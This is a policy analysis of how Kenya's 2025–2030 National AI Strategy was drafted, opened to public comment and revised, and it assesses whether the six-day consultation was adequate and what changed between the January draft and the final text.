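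The ministry did not adopt the request for a welfare system. In the strategy, it names job losses as a key worry of Kenyans and promises that "potential job displacement will be proactively addressed". The most closely related project is a review of existing laws, including employment law (5.3.1). The training projects are mainly meant to produce AI specialists and teach AI in schools, and none is specifically for people who have lost their jobs. No indicator counts jobs lost, though several count new jobs in AI and manufacturing.

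The January draft gives some idea of how a request could be left out. The drafters paired the entries in their table of strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges, asking, for example, how Kenya could use a strength to reduce a challenge, and generated 593 options for action. They graded each option from A, for those "vital to survival as Kenya", to D, for those of unknown or no importance, and built the flagship projects from the A options. The ministry did not publish the options or their grades, or identify who graded them. The drafters may have considered a welfare system and given it a B, or they may never have turned the request into an option.

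## The January 2025 draft, the public comments and the final text

The public could comment on the draft from Tuesday 14 to Sunday 19 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications, and Technology opened consultation*. That gave people six days, only four of them working days.

### The call for comments

In its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2025), a short public notice, Kenya's Ministry of ICT and the Digital Economy wrote that the constitution requires public participation in policymaking, without naming an article, and promised that the comments would "inform its review". People could send comments by email or by post to the chair of the steering committee, care of Principal Secretary Tanui's office in Nairobi, though they would have had to write and post a letter almost immediately.

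The notice included a template for comments, a table with columns for the section of the strategy, the provision, the proposed amendment and the reasons for it. Commenters had to copy out the passage they wanted to change and write the exact wording of its replacement. This format makes comments easy for officials to sort and suits lawyers and lobbyists, who often work this way, but it is awkward for someone who thinks that something is missing. For example, a town hall participant who still wanted a welfare system for displaced workers would have had to find a paragraph to attach the proposal to.

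The draft ran to more than 70 pages and was unfinished. The definition of data privacy was blank, and some tables had placeholder numbers such as "3.x". It also had no foreword, acknowledgments or annex, so readers couldn't learn who had sat on the steering committee or in the working group, or that Germany and the EU had paid for the work. The ministry added all of that to the final version.

### What KICTANet and others sent

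KICTANet asked its members for comments on the morning of Friday 17 January, less than three days before the deadline. Its communications officer, David Indeje, promised in *Contribute to the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025* to compile the answers and forward them to the ministry. He asked members to concentrate on the last two chapters, which cover the vision, guiding principles and flagship projects. Members could respond using the ministry's template or an online form.

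One member replied on the mailing list. He suggested concentrating on the final chapter alone, explained how to propose a change, and pasted in the project tables for easier reading, but proposed no amendments. His tables match those in the copy of the draft that the news site BitcoinKE reposted.

Another message on the list, KICTANet's *Invitation to Review the Draft Kenya AI Strategy 2025–2030*, urged members to help make the strategy "robust" and "flexible". It gave the deadline as 19 January 2024, which was already a year in the past.

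KICTANet does not appear to have published a compiled submission, and comments that members sent through the online form would not appear on the list. No other organisation's written comments seem to be public either. The ministry does not appear to have published the comments, a count of them, or a response explaining which it accepted. It may have received dozens of detailed submissions or almost none.

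### Whether six days was enough

Article 10 of Kenya's constitution lists public participation among the values that bind state bodies when they make or implement policy. In 2019, the Supreme Court explained what this involves in *British American Tobacco Kenya v Cabinet Secretary for the Ministry of Health*. The company lost its challenge to new regulations, in which it had argued, among other things, that the health ministry had not consulted properly.

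The judges said that public participation must be real, not cosmetic. Officials must give people reasonable notice and a reasonable opportunity to contribute, and the public needs to understand the subject. The court set no minimum number of days, because what is reasonable depends on the case. It also accepted that written comments can be enough without hearings, and that a process does not fail just because somebody was not heard.

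Six days looks short by that standard. The draft was long and technical, most Kenyans did not use the internet, and even an organised network like KICTANet reached its members only on the fourth day. The ministry gave no reason for the hurry. It launched the strategy more than nine weeks after comments closed, so it could probably have allowed another fortnight without much delay.

The ministry's best reply is that the comment period came at the end of nine months of workshops, interviews, focus groups and town halls. Tanui evidently saw it this way, because in March 2025 he told reporters at a technology conference in Barcelona that the strategy had "gone through all the necessary preparation and public participation", according to Dealfish's *Kenya to release first-ever National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy by May 2025* (2025). A court that looked at the whole process might well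 agree.

That reply is more convincing for the topics the strategy covers than for its text. People at the town halls talked about how AI might affect their jobs and schools, but they couldn't comment on projects that the drafters hadn't written yet. Only the working group's 24 members saw drafts along the way. For most other people, those six days in January were the only chance to object to a specific project or indicator before the launch.

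### The validation workshops

The two validation workshops gave some outsiders an earlier look. The ministry asked them to validate the methodology, vision, guiding principles, and main themes and pillars. Its list did not include the flagship projects or the indicators, which are the parts that commit the government to action.

The ministry's statement that participants were "largely in agreement" suggests that some disagreed, but it gives no details. The draft already contained the statement in almost the same words, so it cannot describe the public's reaction to the draft. The workshops must have taken place before 14 January, unless the drafters wrote up the result in advance.

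Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy barely changed this account in the final strategy. The methodology section still ends with the workshops, and its eight-step diagram ends with "Stakeholder Presentations". Neither mentions the written comments. CIPIT, however, counts the call for comments as part of the process.

Perhaps nobody thought to update the chapter. But if the ministry had received many useful comments, it would have had good reason to mention them, particularly since it had told the public that the constitution required it to consult them.

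### Changes to the flagship projects

In the January draft, Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy listed 86 flagship projects under the seven themes. The ministry kept all 86 in the final strategy and added one. It changed the substance of about six of the original projects, five of them in the governance and ethics tables.

| Project | January draft | Final strategy |
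|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI training (4.2.2) | "Industry-driven", including cybersecurity | "Ecosystem-driven", with no mention of cybersecurity |
| Applying ethical and safety standards (5.2.2) | Conformity assessments and technical regulations | Adds safety audits |
| Harmonising data, tax and cybersecurity laws (5.3.2) | East and Central Africa | East Africa only |
| Ethical framework (7.2.2) | Defines ethical principles | Also defines AI rights |
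| Inclusivity framework (7.2.5) | Absent | Covers gender, disability and other underrepresented groups |
| Public awareness campaign (7.3.1) | AI rights, misinformation, protection and safe development | Also showcases AI's benefits |
| Ethics education (7.3.2) | Policymakers and civil servants | Government employees |

The inclusivity framework is the most substantial addition. It is broader than the draft's project to promote inclusivity in the collection and use of data. The ministry also added two indicators for it, but set no target for either: the percentage of women in AI, and the percentage of people with disabilities and people from other underrepresented groups.

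The change to the ethical framework filled a gap in the draft, in which the ministry planned a campaign to inform Kenyans of their "AI rights" but no project to determine what those rights were. Adding safety audits made the enforcement project a little more concrete, since an audit can examine a system already in use.

Other edits are harder to interpret. The ministry may have left out Central Africa to be realistic, because Kenya can pursue common laws with its neighbours through the East African Community. But elsewhere in the strategy, the ministry still describes Kenya as a gateway to both East and Central Africa. "Government employees" could be a plainer term for the same people as before, or it could exclude elected politicians, who make policy but are not usually considered employees.

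### Changes to the indicators

The ministry rewrote many more of the performance indicators by which it will judge its own success, and some became better measures. For public awareness, the draft counted campaigns and training workshops, so the ministry could have succeeded by holding events that changed nobody's understanding. The final indicator is an increase in awareness itself, which the ministry would need surveys to measure but which is closer to the project's purpose.

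Some investment indicators became less demanding. The final text drops the draft's indicators for the money going to "100 promising AI-related ventures" and the number of AI startups that raised at least $10 million within five years. A new indicator tracks the share of the National Research Fund that goes to AI, which the government can control more directly.

The ministry had planned to measure training by counting the universities and technical colleges that taught common AI courses, and by recording the share of the workforce with advanced certificates. It replaced these measures with the number of people with "deep AI skills", a term it does not define. Deep skills are closer to what the country needs, but they are harder to count than college courses, and without a definition officials could include almost anyone they chose.

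The emphasis also moved from usefulness to production. The draft measured the percentage of AI models that addressed local challenges, while the final strategy measures the number of "foundational" models developed in Kenya. The ministry could increase that number with models that do little for Kenyan farmers or patients. But it also added an indicator for the share of the population using local AI products in place of foreign ones, which would show whether Kenyans found the products worth using.

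### New passages on sovereignty, security and misuse

The ministry also changed the opening pages. In the executive summary, it added a commitment to protect national interests through data sovereignty, a cybersecurity framework and ethical oversight. In the introduction, it added a warning that people could misuse AI for automated cyberattacks, disinformation or unauthorised surveillance, and a promise to prioritise frameworks that protect against these threats.

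These passages mostly gave more prominence to plans that the draft already contained. In January the ministry had already proposed stricter requirements on where data is kept, a task force on AI-related security threats, and partnerships with technology companies against disinformation. It added no new project on any of these subjects, and it removed cybersecurity from the description of the training project. No flagship project in either version deals specifically with unauthorised surveillance. The planned ethical assessments of public-sector AI could cover it, but those were already in the January draft.

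The vision statement also changed, from making Kenya "an African leader" in AI research, innovation and commercialisation to making it "the regional leader", as quoted in University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). This is a larger claim, since a continent can have several leaders, although "regional" might mean only East Africa. The claim in the executive summary became narrower, changing from "the leading AI hub" to "Africa's leading" hub.

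### Why the changes don't reveal what commenters wanted

Changes made after 19 January may not have come from public comments. Kabogo had just taken over the ministry, and he or his officials could have asked for a stronger passage on security. GIZ could have suggested the inclusivity framework. United Disabled Persons of Kenya, which had convened town halls, could also have suggested it without using the template. In 2024, focus groups had already asked for more control over data, so the drafters could have addressed that subject without a new comment.

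Many of the changes are plainly editorial, such as filling in the definition of data privacy, spelling out abbreviations and correcting facts. The draft referred to a UNESCO survey of 32 African countries but named only 28, and the final version names all 32. The draft also described the EU's AI Act as "expected to come into force on 1st August 2024", which an editor updated after January 2025. The drafters had probably written that passage by the summer of 2024.

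The editing also introduced errors. The paragraphs on emerging technologies appear once in the draft but twice in the final strategy, probably because of a mistake during layout. In the account of the interviews, the draft mentioned "inequitable opportunities" for small companies compared with big technology firms. The final version makes a sharper accusation, that the big firms are "cornering opportunities", and there is no sign that the drafters went back to the interviewees.

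### Mistakes that nobody caught

In both versions, the table of Kenya's limitations includes a note from one of the drafters after a passage on the shortage of AI skills. The note begins "Expand this definition" and asks a colleague to include people outside technical professions. The final text does not expand the definition.

An editor also made the "Conference of the Parties" mistake in three entries in the stakeholder table, including one in the list of AI developers. The phrase normally refers to meetings of countries that have signed a treaty.

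In both versions, the ministry also calls the Kenya National Bureau of Statistics the "Kenya National Bureau of Standards", a mistake that should have been easy for Kenyan readers to spot. The Kenya Bureau of Standards is a different body, which had its own representative in the working group.

None of these mistakes affects what the government plans to do, but the text had passed through a working group, two validation workshops and a public consultation before the launch. Either few people read the middle chapters closely, or their corrections never reached the editor. KICTANet had advised its members to concentrate on the last two chapters, which was sensible with so little time but would have drawn their attention away from all three mistakes.

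### How others judged the process

Most of the published praise comes from organisations that helped to produce the strategy. Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data's *Kenya launches national AI strategy* presents the process as evidence of Kenya's commitment to "participatory and inclusive policymaking", but the Global Partnership ran that process. The launch report from BMZ Digital.Global, which belongs to one of the funders, predicts that the guiding principles will make implementation inclusive.

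Bowmans, the law firm with a seat in the working group, summarised the contents favourably in the statement that Press Portal carried. CIPIT's researchers also mostly describe what the ministry plans, though their *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* is slightly more cautious than the ministry about the national AI risk and safety institute, which it says Kenya will "potentially" develop. All these organisations know the process well and their accounts help establish what happened, but they also had reasons to want the process to look good.

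The University of Cape Town's July 2025 review is more independent, because the university had no known role in the drafting. It lists public participation among the strategy's "hits", along with the vision, guiding principles and choice of priority sectors. It includes participation because the strategy came out of consultation between the state, local communities, civil society and international partners, a description that closely resembles the ministry's own in the executive summary. The reviewer may have accepted the ministry's description, in which case the review adds little evidence about how well the consultation worked.

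Kenya's entry in the OECD's policy database, from April 2026, lists an evaluation of the strategy as planned but not yet done, and describes a monitoring system based on the strategy's goals, projects and indicators. Such a system could show how many data centres Kenya had built or startups it had supported, but would not show how many people commented on the draft in January 2025 or what the ministry did with their comments.
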